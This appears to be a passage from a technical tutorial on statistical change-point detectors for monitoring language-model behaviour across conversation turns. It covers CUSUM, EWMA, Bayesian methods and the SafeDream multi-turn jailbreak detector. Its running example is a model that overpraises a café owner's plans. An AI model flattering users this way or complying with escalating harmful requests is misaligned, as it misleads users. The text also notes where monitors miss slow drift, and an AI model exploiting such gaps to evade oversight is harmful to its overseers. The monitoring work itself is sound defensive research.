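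This baseline adjusts to the level of the conversation, but if the decline begins at turn 1, as *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) observed, there are no normal turns to estimate it from. It also assumes the scores would otherwise stay flat, so it would raise false alarms wherever scores normally rise late in a session. An analyst can reduce this second problem by first subtracting the average curve, then using the reference period to correct what is left.

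A regression on features of the user and the task can handle changes of context. For example,

$$m(t, x_t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 u_t + \beta_3 d_t,$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the user's latest message is an emotional appeal and 0 otherwise, and $d_t$ rates the difficulty of the request. The analyst estimates the coefficients on normal conversations, and the prediction errors supply $s$. The method assumes that the features cover what matters and that their effects are the same for new users. If nobody coded for sarcasm, a sarcastic user can still set off an alarm.

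Adding the previous score as a feature accounts for the dependence of replies on earlier ones, but it also removes much of a lasting change. Suppose that 60% of any deviation carries over to the next turn and that the mean then rises from 2 to 4. The first new score is on average 2 points above its prediction. The next prediction is $2 + 0.6 \times (4 - 2) = 3.2$, so the average score of 4 exceeds it by only 0.8 points.

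The fourth option updates the baseline as turns arrive, for instance by using the mean of the previous ten scores. It needs no past conversations and adapts to a new topic without anyone having to code it. It assumes that anything lasting is normal. In the running example, the baseline starts to absorb the change almost at once:

| Turn | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
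| Score | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Above the mean of turns 1 to 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Above the mean of the previous ten turns | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

By turn 19, a reply that scores a full point above the old level is below its baseline.

Slow drift is even harder to see this way. If the score rises by $b$ per turn, it is always $b(k+1)/2$ above the mean of the previous $k$ turns. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the difference is 0.55, less than one standard deviation in the running example. After 50 turns the score has risen by 5 points, half the scale, but the difference is still 0.55.

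Disease surveillance has the same problem, because the first cases of an outbreak can enter the baseline and hide the rest. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes one rule whose baseline is the seven counts just before the current one, and another that skips the two most recent counts. *Evaluation of the application of sequence data to the identification of outbreaks* leaves four weeks between the baseline and the weeks under test. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* also corrects suspiciously high values before they enter the baseline.

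These measures help more with steps than with slow drift. Skipping two turns raises the difference in the example from 0.55 to 0.75, but it then stays constant again. Correcting high values has no effect if no single value is high enough to be suspicious. It's safer to also compare the moving average with a fixed starting level. After the same 50 turns, the average is 4.45 points above that level.

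### Harm that the model provoked

Users react to the model, but adjusting for their messages treats those messages as an outside influence. Lu and colleagues note that the user's message, which strongly predicts the model's next reply, depends on the conversation so far.

Suppose the café model overpraises the owner's forecast at turn 8. The owner gets excited and starts planning a second café, and the model endorses that plan too. A regression that predicts more agreement after excited messages will give these replies residuals near zero, even though the model's own praise caused the excitement.

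The effect can be large. Suppose unsupported agreement normally averages 2 after calm messages and 4 after excited ones, and the model's flattery raises the share of excited messages from 10% to 60%. The average score rises from 2.2 to 3.2, while the average residual stays at zero.

To avoid missing this harm, analysts can compute a second residual using only information the model couldn't have influenced, such as the assigned task and the user's first message. If the second residual rises and the fully adjusted one doesn't, the user's messages have changed, and someone should read the transcript to find out why. Tests with scripted users avoid the problem but can't measure it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, for example, all the earlier conversation was written in advance, so no user could react to the model under test.

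### Does drift level off?

If ordinary drift levels off, a baseline may need only an early rise followed by a plateau. Dongre and colleagues argue that it does. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

Here $q_t$ is the tested model's probability distribution over what comes next at turn $t$, and $p_t$ is the distribution from a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the user's original goal and the same history. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

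They describe its course with the recurrence

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a systematic push up or down that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise, and $\delta_t \ge 0$ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the changes, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, and take $-a/b$. A negative $b$ means that high values tend to be followed by falls, which they interpret as a restoring force.

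The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. The fitted level was 14.8 for Llama 3.1 70B and 20.4 for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Reminders of the goal reduced the average divergence in the customer task by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A judge's ratings of how well the replies matched the customer's profile and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. However, the fitted level with reminders fell to 17.6 for the 8B model but rose to 15.7 for the 70B model, even though Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent downward shift.

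The evidence for a restoring force is weak. If $D_t$ were independent noise around a mean $\mu$, the expected change from $D_t$ would be $\mu - D_t$, so the fitted line would have a slope of −1 and explain half the variance. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. These data are consistent with a stable level, but there is no sign of a gradual pull back toward it.

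One of the fits contradicts the theory. In the linear model, any deviation is multiplied by $1 + b$ at the next turn, so it dies out only if $1 + b$ lies between −1 and 1. For the 8B model with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, so each deviation would flip sign and grow by 44% every turn. This is probably because there was too little data. The fitted levels match those of the rewriting task, which has eight turns and therefore only seven turn-to-turn changes.

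Judge ratings may change even when the divergence $D_t$ stays flat. Both models read the same history, so if that history pulls both toward a casual style, the gap between them can stay constant while the behavior gets worse.

Other studies found plateaus with different measures. *AMEL* (2026) placed 5 to 50 earlier yes-or-no evaluations before a test question, 90% of them with the same answer, and the resulting bias did not grow with the number of evaluations. The early shift in manner that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions declined slightly afterward. But the off-protocol replies that Viranda and colleagues measured peaked late, and in Tang and colleagues' tests models kept collapsing through turn 25. Plateaus seem common enough to test for, but analysts should check for them separately in each behavior and kind of task.

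### Adapting to mild shifts

A baseline for one kind of user may stop working when the mix of users changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that adjusts to such changes but still raises an alarm when the system gets worse. In the paper's example, a model predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patients' records. If more young adults arrive, the model should still work well, because it has seen many of them and their risk is easy to predict. But if a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the relationship between age and risk changes, and the hospital needs to know.

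WATCH runs two monitors side by side. The main one compares how unusual each new result is with earlier results. If $v_i$ measures how unusual result $i$ is, the comparison gives a p-value,

$$p_t = \sum_i w_i \left[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_t\} + u_t \mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_t\}\right].$$

The sum runs over the earlier results and the new one, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. At first all the weights are equal, so $p_t$ is roughly the share of results more unusual than the new one. As long as nothing changes, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor computes the winnings from a running bet against this even spread, and raises an alarm if they pass a threshold.

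The second monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change in them, WATCH starts to estimate which earlier cases resemble the new inputs and gives those cases more weight. Suppose a chatbot's record contains 90 replies to calm users, all with agreement scores below 4, and 10 replies to upset users, 5 of them with scores above 4. A new reply has a score of 4. With equal weights, about 5% of the record is higher, so the reply looks unusual. If the chatbot now serves only upset users, WATCH shifts the weight to the 10 replies to upset users. Half of those have higher scores, so the new reply looks ordinary.

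If the weighted p-values are still unevenly spread, the main monitor raises an alarm. If the second monitor has also detected a change, the new inputs are probably too different from the old ones for reweighting to work. Otherwise, the relationship between input and outcome has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on photographs, among other data, by artificially brightening some of them. When more than half the photographs were unaltered and the rest only slightly brightened, an ordinary monitor of the same type raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When only 30% were unaltered and the rest were strongly brightened, WATCH did raise an alarm. On medical spending data, WATCH detected a harmful change after 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracked the prediction errors directly. With one observation per turn, a 20-turn conversation would end long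 before reaching 116 observations.

The theory doesn't fit single conversations well either. In a correction to the paper, Prinster and colleagues added the condition that each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Order matters in a conversation, because a model that has just conceded a point is in a different position from one that conceded it ten turns ago and has since taken it back. WATCH is therefore better suited to a stream of separate conversations with one score each. Even there, reweighting can hide harm that the chatbot provoked, because upsetting users changes the inputs it receives.

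## Raising an alarm while the conversation runs

After every reply, an online detector computes one number from the scores so far. It raises an alarm the first time that number reaches a threshold. Xie writes the number as a statistic $W_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)$, and the common detectors differ mainly in the formula for $W_t$. CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is the natural one to start with because its formula follows directly from comparing the hypothesis that the behavior has changed with the hypothesis that it hasn't.

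### Deriving CUSUM

Let $p_0$ be the density of the scores in the normal regime and $p_1$ their density in the new one. Suppose the change came at turn $k$. The scores before $k$ have the same density whether or not a change followed, so they cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio of "change at $k$" to "no change" is a sum over the later turns only:

$$L_{k,t} = \sum_{i=k}^{t} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = \log\frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_0(y_i)}.$$

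Nobody knows $k$, so CUSUM takes the $k$ that gives the largest sum. It also allows for the possibility that no change has happened yet. As *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* (2018) explains, that possibility has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, which keeps the statistic from going negative. When a new score arrives, all the earlier sums grow by the same $\ell_t$, so the largest stays the largest and there is no need to recompute the others:

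$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

For the Gaussian model of the running example, with means 2 and 4 and variance 0.5, the increment is

$$\ell_t = \frac{4-2}{0.5}\left(y_t - \frac{2+4}{2}\right) = 4(y_t - 3).$$

A score below 3 lowers the sum and a score above 3 raises it. The average increment is −4 before the change and +4 after it.

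| Turn | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Increment | −8 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

No score before turn 13 exceeds 3, so the sum stays at zero through turn 12. Under this model, setting $h = 6.9$ gives at least 1,000 turns on average before a false alarm. With that setting, the alarm comes at turn 15, a delay of two turns.

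The reset to zero keeps the earlier normal replies from canceling out the evidence in the later abnormal ones. Without it, the twelve normal replies would bring the running total to −48 after turn 12, and the eight abnormal ones would raise it only to −16 by turn 20.

The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the theoretical case for CUSUM. The *average run length* (ARL) is the mean number of turns before a false alarm when nothing changes. If the scores are independent and their densities before and after the change are known, a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any detector with at least the same ARL. Neither condition holds exactly for a conversation, so this result is a reason to try CUSUM first but doesn't guarantee that it will perform best.

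One weakness is that a single reply can cause an alarm. In the small example, a score of 5 adds 8 to the sum, which is enough. An analyst who cares only about lasting changes can cap each increment, say at 4. An isolated 5 then raises the sum to 4, and the next ordinary reply returns it to zero. The real change still causes an alarm at turn 15, when the capped sum reaches 8.

The formula also detects only increases. To detect a fall in the scores, the analyst runs a second sum with the signs reversed. To detect a return to normal after an alarm, it is better to start a new sum with $p_0$ and $p_1$ swapped than to wait for the old one to fall. The old sum is at 32 by turn 20 and would take about eight normal replies to return to zero.

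### When the change began

An alarm shows at most that something changed earlier, and it may be false, as Saha and Ramdas (2025) stress in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*. CUSUM gives a simple estimate of the change point, which is the turn after the sum was last zero. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to find where the suspicious part of a prompt begins. In the running example, the alarm comes at turn 15 and the sum was last zero at turn 12, so the estimate is turn 13, which is correct.

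The increments also show how certain the estimate is. Moving the change point from turn 13 to turn 14 drops one increment of 4 from the sum, so the scores are $e^4 \approx 55$ times as probable under a change at turn 13 as under a change at turn 14. The ratio is the same when turn 13 is compared with turn 12 or turn 15. If the change were smaller, several turns would fit almost equally well.

Saha and Ramdas turn this kind of comparison into a confidence set by testing each turn up to the alarm as a possible change point and keeping those the test doesn't reject. They guarantee coverage only for alarms that come at or after the change. The usual guarantee, that the set contains the true change point 95% of the time, is impossible for a detector with a finite ARL because some alarms come before any change. Their method works with any detector, but the user must run that detector on normal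 data or know how often it stops early.

### EWMA, Page–Hinkley and Shiryaev–Roberts

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) needs no model of the new regime. It mixes each new score with the previous average,

$$Z_t = \lambda y_t + (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1,$$

so old scores fade gradually instead of dropping out all at once, as they do from a moving window. With $\lambda = 1$ only the latest score counts. For independent scores with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $Z_t$ settles at $\sigma^2\lambda/(2-\lambda)$. In the running example, $\lambda = 0.2$ gives a standard deviation of 0.24, and an alarm limit three standard deviations above the normal mean is 2.71.

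EWMA works best for small, lasting shifts. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) compared it with a rule that uses only the latest observation. In noisier settings, for shifts of 1% to 5%, EWMA needed about 15% to 40% fewer inspections to raise an alarm. For shifts of 10% or more, both rules needed only one or two inspections. The best weight depends on the size of the shift. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compared three weights and found that 0.152 was best for a shift of half a standard deviation and 0.25 was best for a shift of two standard deviations.

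EWMA still depends on a good estimate of the normal spread. In an example from *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008), raising the true variance from 1 to 1.1 without adjusting the limit cut the ARL from 500 to 215. A variance estimate based on eight early turns will often be off by much more than 10%.

The Page–Hinkley test is common in machine learning and looks different from CUSUM on paper. *NOMAD* (2025) gives the usual formula. With $\bar y_t$ for the mean of all scores up to turn $t$ and $\delta$ for a tolerance, it computes

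$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (y_i - \bar y_i - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $m_t$ exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than a threshold. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that subtracting the running minimum is mathematically the same as resetting at zero. The real difference is in the baseline. Quality control uses a target or an estimate from earlier data, while Page–Hinkley usually takes the mean of everything so far, including the current score.

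The running mean, like any baseline that updates as turns arrive, gradually absorbs the new regime. In the running example, $\delta = 1$ is half the size of the change and corresponds to the CUSUM above. With this $\delta$ and the baseline fixed at 2, the statistic is 8 at turn 20, but with the running mean it is only 3.9. The alarm still comes at turn 15 because the mean already includes twelve normal turns, but a change at turn 4 would have been much harder to detect. Franck and colleagues suggest at least leaving the current score out of the mean. *Metric Hub* (2026) recommends the test for small, consistent shifts but warns that it can lag behind sudden ones, and that a badly chosen tolerance leads to frequent false alarms or missed changes.

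The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure keeps the likelihood ratios of CUSUM but adds up the evidence for every possible change point instead of taking the best one:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell_t}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

In the example, $R_t$ is 56 at turn 13, 57 at turn 14 and about 172,000 at turn 15. The exponential of the CUSUM sum is 55, 55 and about 163,000, so the two hardly differ here, though they can over long periods. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for the "stationary" average delay. According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), that criterion suits a change in the distant future, after the detector has already raised and recovered from many false alarms. It therefore suits a chatbot operator who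 watches a stream of replies for months, but not a 20-turn conversation.

### Bayesian online change-point detection

If the analyst can say how often changes happen, the same likelihood ratios give a probability. Suppose each turn has a chance $\rho$ of being the change point, given that no change has come before. Let $q_t$ be the probability, given the scores so far, that the change has already happened. Shiryaev's rule, which Xie and colleagues also describe, updates it in two steps:

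$$\tilde q = q_{t-1} + (1-q_{t-1})\rho, \qquad q_t = \frac{\tilde q\, e^{\ell_t}}{\tilde q\, e^{\ell_t} + 1 - \tilde q}.$$

The first step allows for a new change, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new score. With $\rho = 0.05$, the probability of a change in the running example is 0.1% at turn 12, 75% at turn 13, 76% at turn 14 and 99.99% at turn 15. These probabilities are easier to explain than a CUSUM value, but they depend on $\rho$ and on knowing both densities.

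*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) drops the second requirement. It tracks the *run length*, the number of turns since the current regime began, and keeps a probability for each possible value. Each regime has its own unknown parameters, such as a mean, drawn independently from a prior distribution. The *hazard rate* $H$ is the chance that a regime ends once it has lasted a given number of turns. If regime lengths follow a geometric distribution with mean $\lambda$, the hazard rate is constant at $1/\lambda$.

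After each new score, the algorithm does the following:

1. For every possible run length, it computes how probable the new score was, using only the scores from that run.
2. It multiplies each run's probability by this value and by $1-H$, and makes the run one turn longer.
3. It adds up the same products with $H$ in place of $1-H$. The total is the probability that a new run starts next.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and updates the estimated parameters of each run.

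In the running example, suppose each regime's mean has a normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the variance stays at 0.5, and $H = 1/20$. After turn 13, there is a 37% probability that the current regime began at that turn and a 50% probability that it began at turn 1. Turn 14 changes little. After turn 15, the probabilities are 76% for a start at turn 13, 15% for turn 15, and less than 1% for turn 1. Shiryaev's rule was already at 75% after turn 13 because it had the two correct means, while the Bayesian detector had to estimate the old mean from the scores and allow for almost any new one.

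A usable rule is to raise an alarm when a new regime has probably begun within the last few turns. The probability that one began within the last three turns stays below 10% through turn 12, then goes to 42%, 44% and 95% over the next three turns. An alarm based on a run length of zero would not work. In Adams and MacKay's numbering, a run length of zero means that the next score starts a new run. With a constant hazard, steps 2 and 3 make the probability of that outcome exactly $H$ after every turn, whatever the scores are, so the alarm could not detect a change.

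The method's main advantage is that the analyst can replace the model of the scores without changing the rest. Adams and MacKay used it to find shifts in the mean of measurements from a well, in the variance of daily stock returns and in the rate of coal-mining disasters. The variance version could detect when a language model begins to alternate between outright rejection and full acceptance while its average score stays the same. The amount of computation grows with the number of turns, but this isn't a problem in a conversation.

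On the running example, all these detectors reach the same verdict:

| Detector | Turn 12 | Turn 13 | Turn 14 | Turn 15 | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 6.9 |
| EWMA, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 1.93 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| Page–Hinkley, $\delta = 1$ | 0 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 2.23 | 1.73 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.02 | 56 | 57 | 172,000 | 1,000 |
| Bayesian, new regime in last three turns | 5% | 42% | 44% | 95% | 90% |

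The limits don't correspond to equal false-alarm rates, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. Its results mostly reflect the data. One score of 4 isn't enough to raise an alarm, a 3 is weak evidence either way, and a 5 is decisive. The choice of detector matters more when the change is gradual or of unknown size, or when replies depend on one another.

### Changes of unknown size

A CUSUM designed for a rise from 2 to 4 works poorly if the scores rise only to 3. The average increment after the change is then $4(3-3) = 0$, so the sum does not climb steadily. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 3 has the increment $2(y_t - 2.5)$, which averages 1 per turn after such a change, so the sum needs about seven turns to reach 6.9. It also detects the larger change in the running example, where its sum goes to 3, 4 and 9 and the alarm again comes at turn 15. Franck and colleagues therefore base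 the design on the smallest shift that the analyst wants to detect quickly.

Another solution is to let the data choose the size. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) version of CUSUM maximizes over both the change point and the new mean. For a rise from a known mean $\mu_0$ with known variance,

$$W_t = \max_{k \le t} \frac{\left(\max\{0,\sum_{i=k}^{t} (y_i - \mu_0)\}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2 (t-k+1)}.$$

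In the example this gives 4, 4.5 and 12 at turns 13 to 15. Picking the best size also makes it easier to fit noise, so the same threshold produces more false alarms than in plain CUSUM. Xie and colleagues describe a related version that averages over possible sizes instead. They note that neither version generally has a simple recursion, which is a serious problem for fast sensors but hardly matters for 20 scores.

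If even the form of the densities is unknown, *E-detectors* (2022) offers versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts that guarantee a minimum average run length (ARL) under weaker assumptions, which don't include independence.

### Gradual changes

A slow drift has no single $p_1$. Suppose the average score rises from 2 by 0.1 per turn. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM for a rise to 4 stays at zero until the average passes 3, which takes ten turns, and reaches 6.9 after 16. The CUSUM for a rise to 3 starts to grow after five turns and reaches 6.9 after 13. Page–Hinkley with $\delta = 1$ is slower than both because its baseline rises with the scores, so the latest score is a point above the running mean only after 20 turns.

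For drift, it is therefore better to use a fixed baseline with either a small design shift or an EWMA with a small $\lambda$. Bayesian online detection is a poor fit in its basic form because it assumes a constant mean within each regime. It has to represent a slope as a series of short regimes or as one long regime with unusually high scores at the end. Xie and colleagues describe CUSUM variants for changes that pass through several phases before they settle. These variants suit a model that goes from objecting to hedging to agreeing, if the analyst can describe the scores in each phase.

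### Correlated replies

When replies depend on earlier ones, the simple detectors raise too many false alarms. Suppose again that 60% of any deviation carries over to the next turn. A chance score of 4 in the normal regime adds 4 to the CUSUM. If scores were independent, the next increment would average −4 and cancel it. With the carry-over, the next two increments average +0.8 and −1.1, so the sum stays near 4 and one more slightly high reply can set off an alarm. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports this problem in data from a simulated wireless network. Applied to every sample, the Page–Hinkley recursion raised about ten times too many alarms. The remedy was to average the data in blocks of 100, but conversations have too few turns for that.

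The better remedy for conversations is to compute the likelihood ratio from conditional densities, which Xie and colleagues call the generalized CUSUM:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{f_{1,t}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{f_{0,t}(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

In the running example with 60% carry-over and the same overall variance, the increment becomes $2.5(y_t - 0.6y_{t-1} - 1.2)$ once the new regime is under way, and averages +1 per turn instead of +4. Like a baseline that includes the previous score, the correction prevents false alarms but slows the response to a real change. EWMA and the Bayesian detector need a similar correction, because the usual limits for EWMA assume independent scores and the basic model of Adams and MacKay assumes independence within each regime.

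*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* ran CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA and two other detectors on 100-turn dialogues to test how much they can find in a single long conversation.

### Learned increments

An analyst often has no formula for $p_0$ and $p_1$ but does have labeled examples of replies from both regimes. A classifier trained on them can supply the increments. If it outputs the probability $\hat p_t$ that reply $t$ belongs to the new regime, its log-odds are

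$$\log\frac{\hat p_t}{1-\hat p_t} \approx \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of new-regime replies in the training data. With equal shares the last term is zero and the log-odds estimate the likelihood ratio directly. If only 10% of the training replies come from the new regime, every increment is 2.2 too low, and the analyst should add that amount back.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses a more robust correction. The task there is to find the token at which a model's text begins to depart from its source material. The detector subtracts a reference value $k$ halfway between the classifier's average log-odds on faithful tokens and on hallucinated ones:

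$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{\hat p_t}{1-\hat p_t} - k\right).$$

The increments then average below zero before the change and above zero after it, even if the classifier is over- or underconfident. CUSUM needs both conditions because the sum climbs toward a false alarm if the average before the change is positive, and real changes tend to go unnoticed if the average after the change is negative.

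Getting the signs right doesn't make the detector fast. Let $Y$ be the increment, and let $\omega > 0$ solve $\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\omega Y}] = 1$, where $\mathbb{E}_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ are averages before and after the change. For independent increments and a high threshold, Itkin gives the approximation

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \text{ARL}}{I}, \qquad I = \omega\, \mathbb{E}_1[Y] \le D.$$

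$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new regime from the old, and $I$ equals $D$ only if the score is a linear function of the true log-likelihood ratio. With any other score, the delay is $D/I$ times as long. In the running example, $D$ is 4, so a classifier that separated the two regimes by the same distance but had twice the variance would have $I = 2$ and take twice as long to detect the change.

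Itkin measured this loss on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The features carried an estimated 3.5 units of information per token, but the log-odds of a recurrent neural network captured only 0.78, a 4.5-fold shortfall. Rescaling the log-odds can't help, because it changes $\omega$ and $\mathbb{E}_1[Y]$ by inverse factors. Transforming them nonlinearly to fit the labels better recovered only 12%.

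At an ARL of 100 tokens, the resulting CUSUM took 11.5 tokens on average to detect the hallucinations it caught, compared with 30.8 for a linear classifier without accumulation. Most of that gain came from replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one, which cut the delay by 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. But the detector caught only 24% of the hallucinations, so averaging over those alone makes it look much faster than it is. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the averages rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

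If a classifier reads the whole history, its log-odds at turn 15 already include the evidence from turns 13 and 14, so summing the scores across turns counts the same replies several times. In this experiment, the correlation between neighboring scores was 0.94. A classifier that scores only the latest exchange is easier to combine with CUSUM. If the classifier needs the history, its threshold has to come from complete normal conversations rather than from a formula that assumes independent scores.

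### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned CUSUM for whole conversations, meant to warn that a user is leading a model toward harmful content before the model complies. Just before each reply, the detector projects the internal activations of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, onto five directions linked to refusal, adds 64 learned features, and converts the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. CUSUM then accumulates the log-odds of that score, minus their average in benign conversations.

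When the sum is high but still below the threshold, a small network predicts how the risk would develop over the next three turns. It makes eight predictions with user messages drawn from harmful conversations and eight with messages from benign ones. If the two sets of predictions differ enough, the detector raises an alarm early.

Yan and colleagues measure timeliness by the *lead*, the number of turns from the alarm to the first harmful reply. Their method had an average lead of 1.11 turns on their main benchmark and 1.20 and 1.06 on two others, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of benign conversations. The best of eight other methods, a model retrained to refuse more reliably, had a lead of 0.38 turns on the main benchmark and a false-positive rate of 5.9%.

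Removing one component at a time shows what CUSUM contributes:

| Version | Lead (turns) | False positives | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 1.11 | 7.9% | 88.7% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 13.8% | 93.8% |
| Without predicted futures | 0.53 | 10.2% | 75.4% |

Without CUSUM, the detector was faster and caught more, but it raised false alarms in nearly twice as many benign conversations. This tradeoff is usual when a detector waits for evidence to accumulate. Comparing both versions at the same false-positive rate would be more informative, since a stricter threshold would also have reduced false alarms in the version without CUSUM.

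For each harmful conversation, GPT-4o wrote a harmless one on the same topic and of similar length, and three safety classifiers checked every turn, so a detector can't succeed by recognizing dangerous topics. It could still pick up on GPT-4o's style, and the evidence on that is mixed. A network that processed each turn separately could barely tell the two kinds of conversation apart. But according to Yan and colleagues, the detector is reduced to single-turn classification without its model of how conversations develop, and that version still caught 83.0% of the harmful conversations with 9.8% false positives.

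The lead also depends on how harmful replies are labeled. The same three classifiers, rather than people, labeled the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. If one flag is enough, the first harmful reply comes earlier and the average lead on the main benchmark falls from 1.11 turns to −1.53, so the alarm comes after the harmful reply on average. If all three must agree, the lead is 1.54 turns. The detector stayed ahead of the four other methods in this comparison under every definition, so its ranking is more reliable than the size of its lead.

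Conversations on the main benchmark average about five turns, which leaves little time for evidence to build up or for false alarms to occur. This matters when the detector subtracts the benign average, because the increments then average zero in normal conversations, whereas the midpoint that Itkin uses makes them negative on average. In the running example, subtracting the benign average would change the increment from $4(y_t - 3)$ to $4(y_t - 2)$. The sum would then reach 8 at turn 6 and cause a false alarm. A higher threshold can compensate over five turns, but over 50 the sum has much more time to cross it by chance.

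## Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold depends on how long the detector runs and how the analyst counts false alarms. Xie's general rule is to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare under a reference regime, in which nothing changes. "Rare" can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition matters for short conversations.

### Measures of false alarms and delay

Let $\tau$ be the turn of the alarm, with $\tau = \infty$ if none comes. Write $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ for probabilities and averages when nothing ever changes, and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ for averages when the change point is $\nu$. Then

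$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau], \qquad p_T = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le T), \qquad d_\nu = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau - \nu \mid \tau \ge \nu].$$

The average run length (ARL) assumes that a normal conversation could go on forever. The false-alarm probability $p_T$ is the share of normal conversations of $T$ turns that trigger an alarm. The expected delay $d_\nu$ is the average over runs with no false alarm before the change. It can vary with the change point, so theorists usually report its largest value, as Xie and colleagues explain.

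If false alarms come at a steady rate, the probability $p_T$ of a false alarm within $T$ turns is about $1 - e^{-T/\text{ARL}}$. An ARL of 1,000 turns then means false alarms in about 2% of normal 20-turn conversations. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) uses this formula for heart-attack patients. With an ARL of 180 measurements, the formula gives a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements. The detector raised an alarm within 60 measurements for 39% of the patients who survived, probably because survivors' potassium levels change too. Conversations that end well may also contain real changes, so an alarm in one of them is not necessarily false.

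The ARL alone does not limit early false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of an alarm that goes off at step 1 or step 7 with equal probability, which has an ARL of 4. If the two times were turn 1 and turn 1,999, the ARL would be 1,000, but half of all normal 20-turn conversations would still have a false alarm.

Factories have a similar problem with short production runs. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* replaces the ARL with a truncated version that counts a run of $T$ inspections without an alarm as $T+1$. This number is hard to interpret because it changes little as false alarms become more common. Over 20 turns with a constant false-alarm rate per turn, it only falls from 20.8 to 19.0 when the share of conversations with a false alarm rises from 2% to 18%. For conversations of limited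 length, $p_T$ is easier to understand.

### The shortest possible delay

A stricter threshold makes the detector wait for more evidence. With $D$ again the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new regime from the old, each new-regime score adds $D$ nats of evidence on average. (One nat multiplies the likelihood ratio by $e$, about 2.7.) When the ARL is large, the worst-case average delay of any detector satisfies

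$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \text{ARL}}{D}.$$

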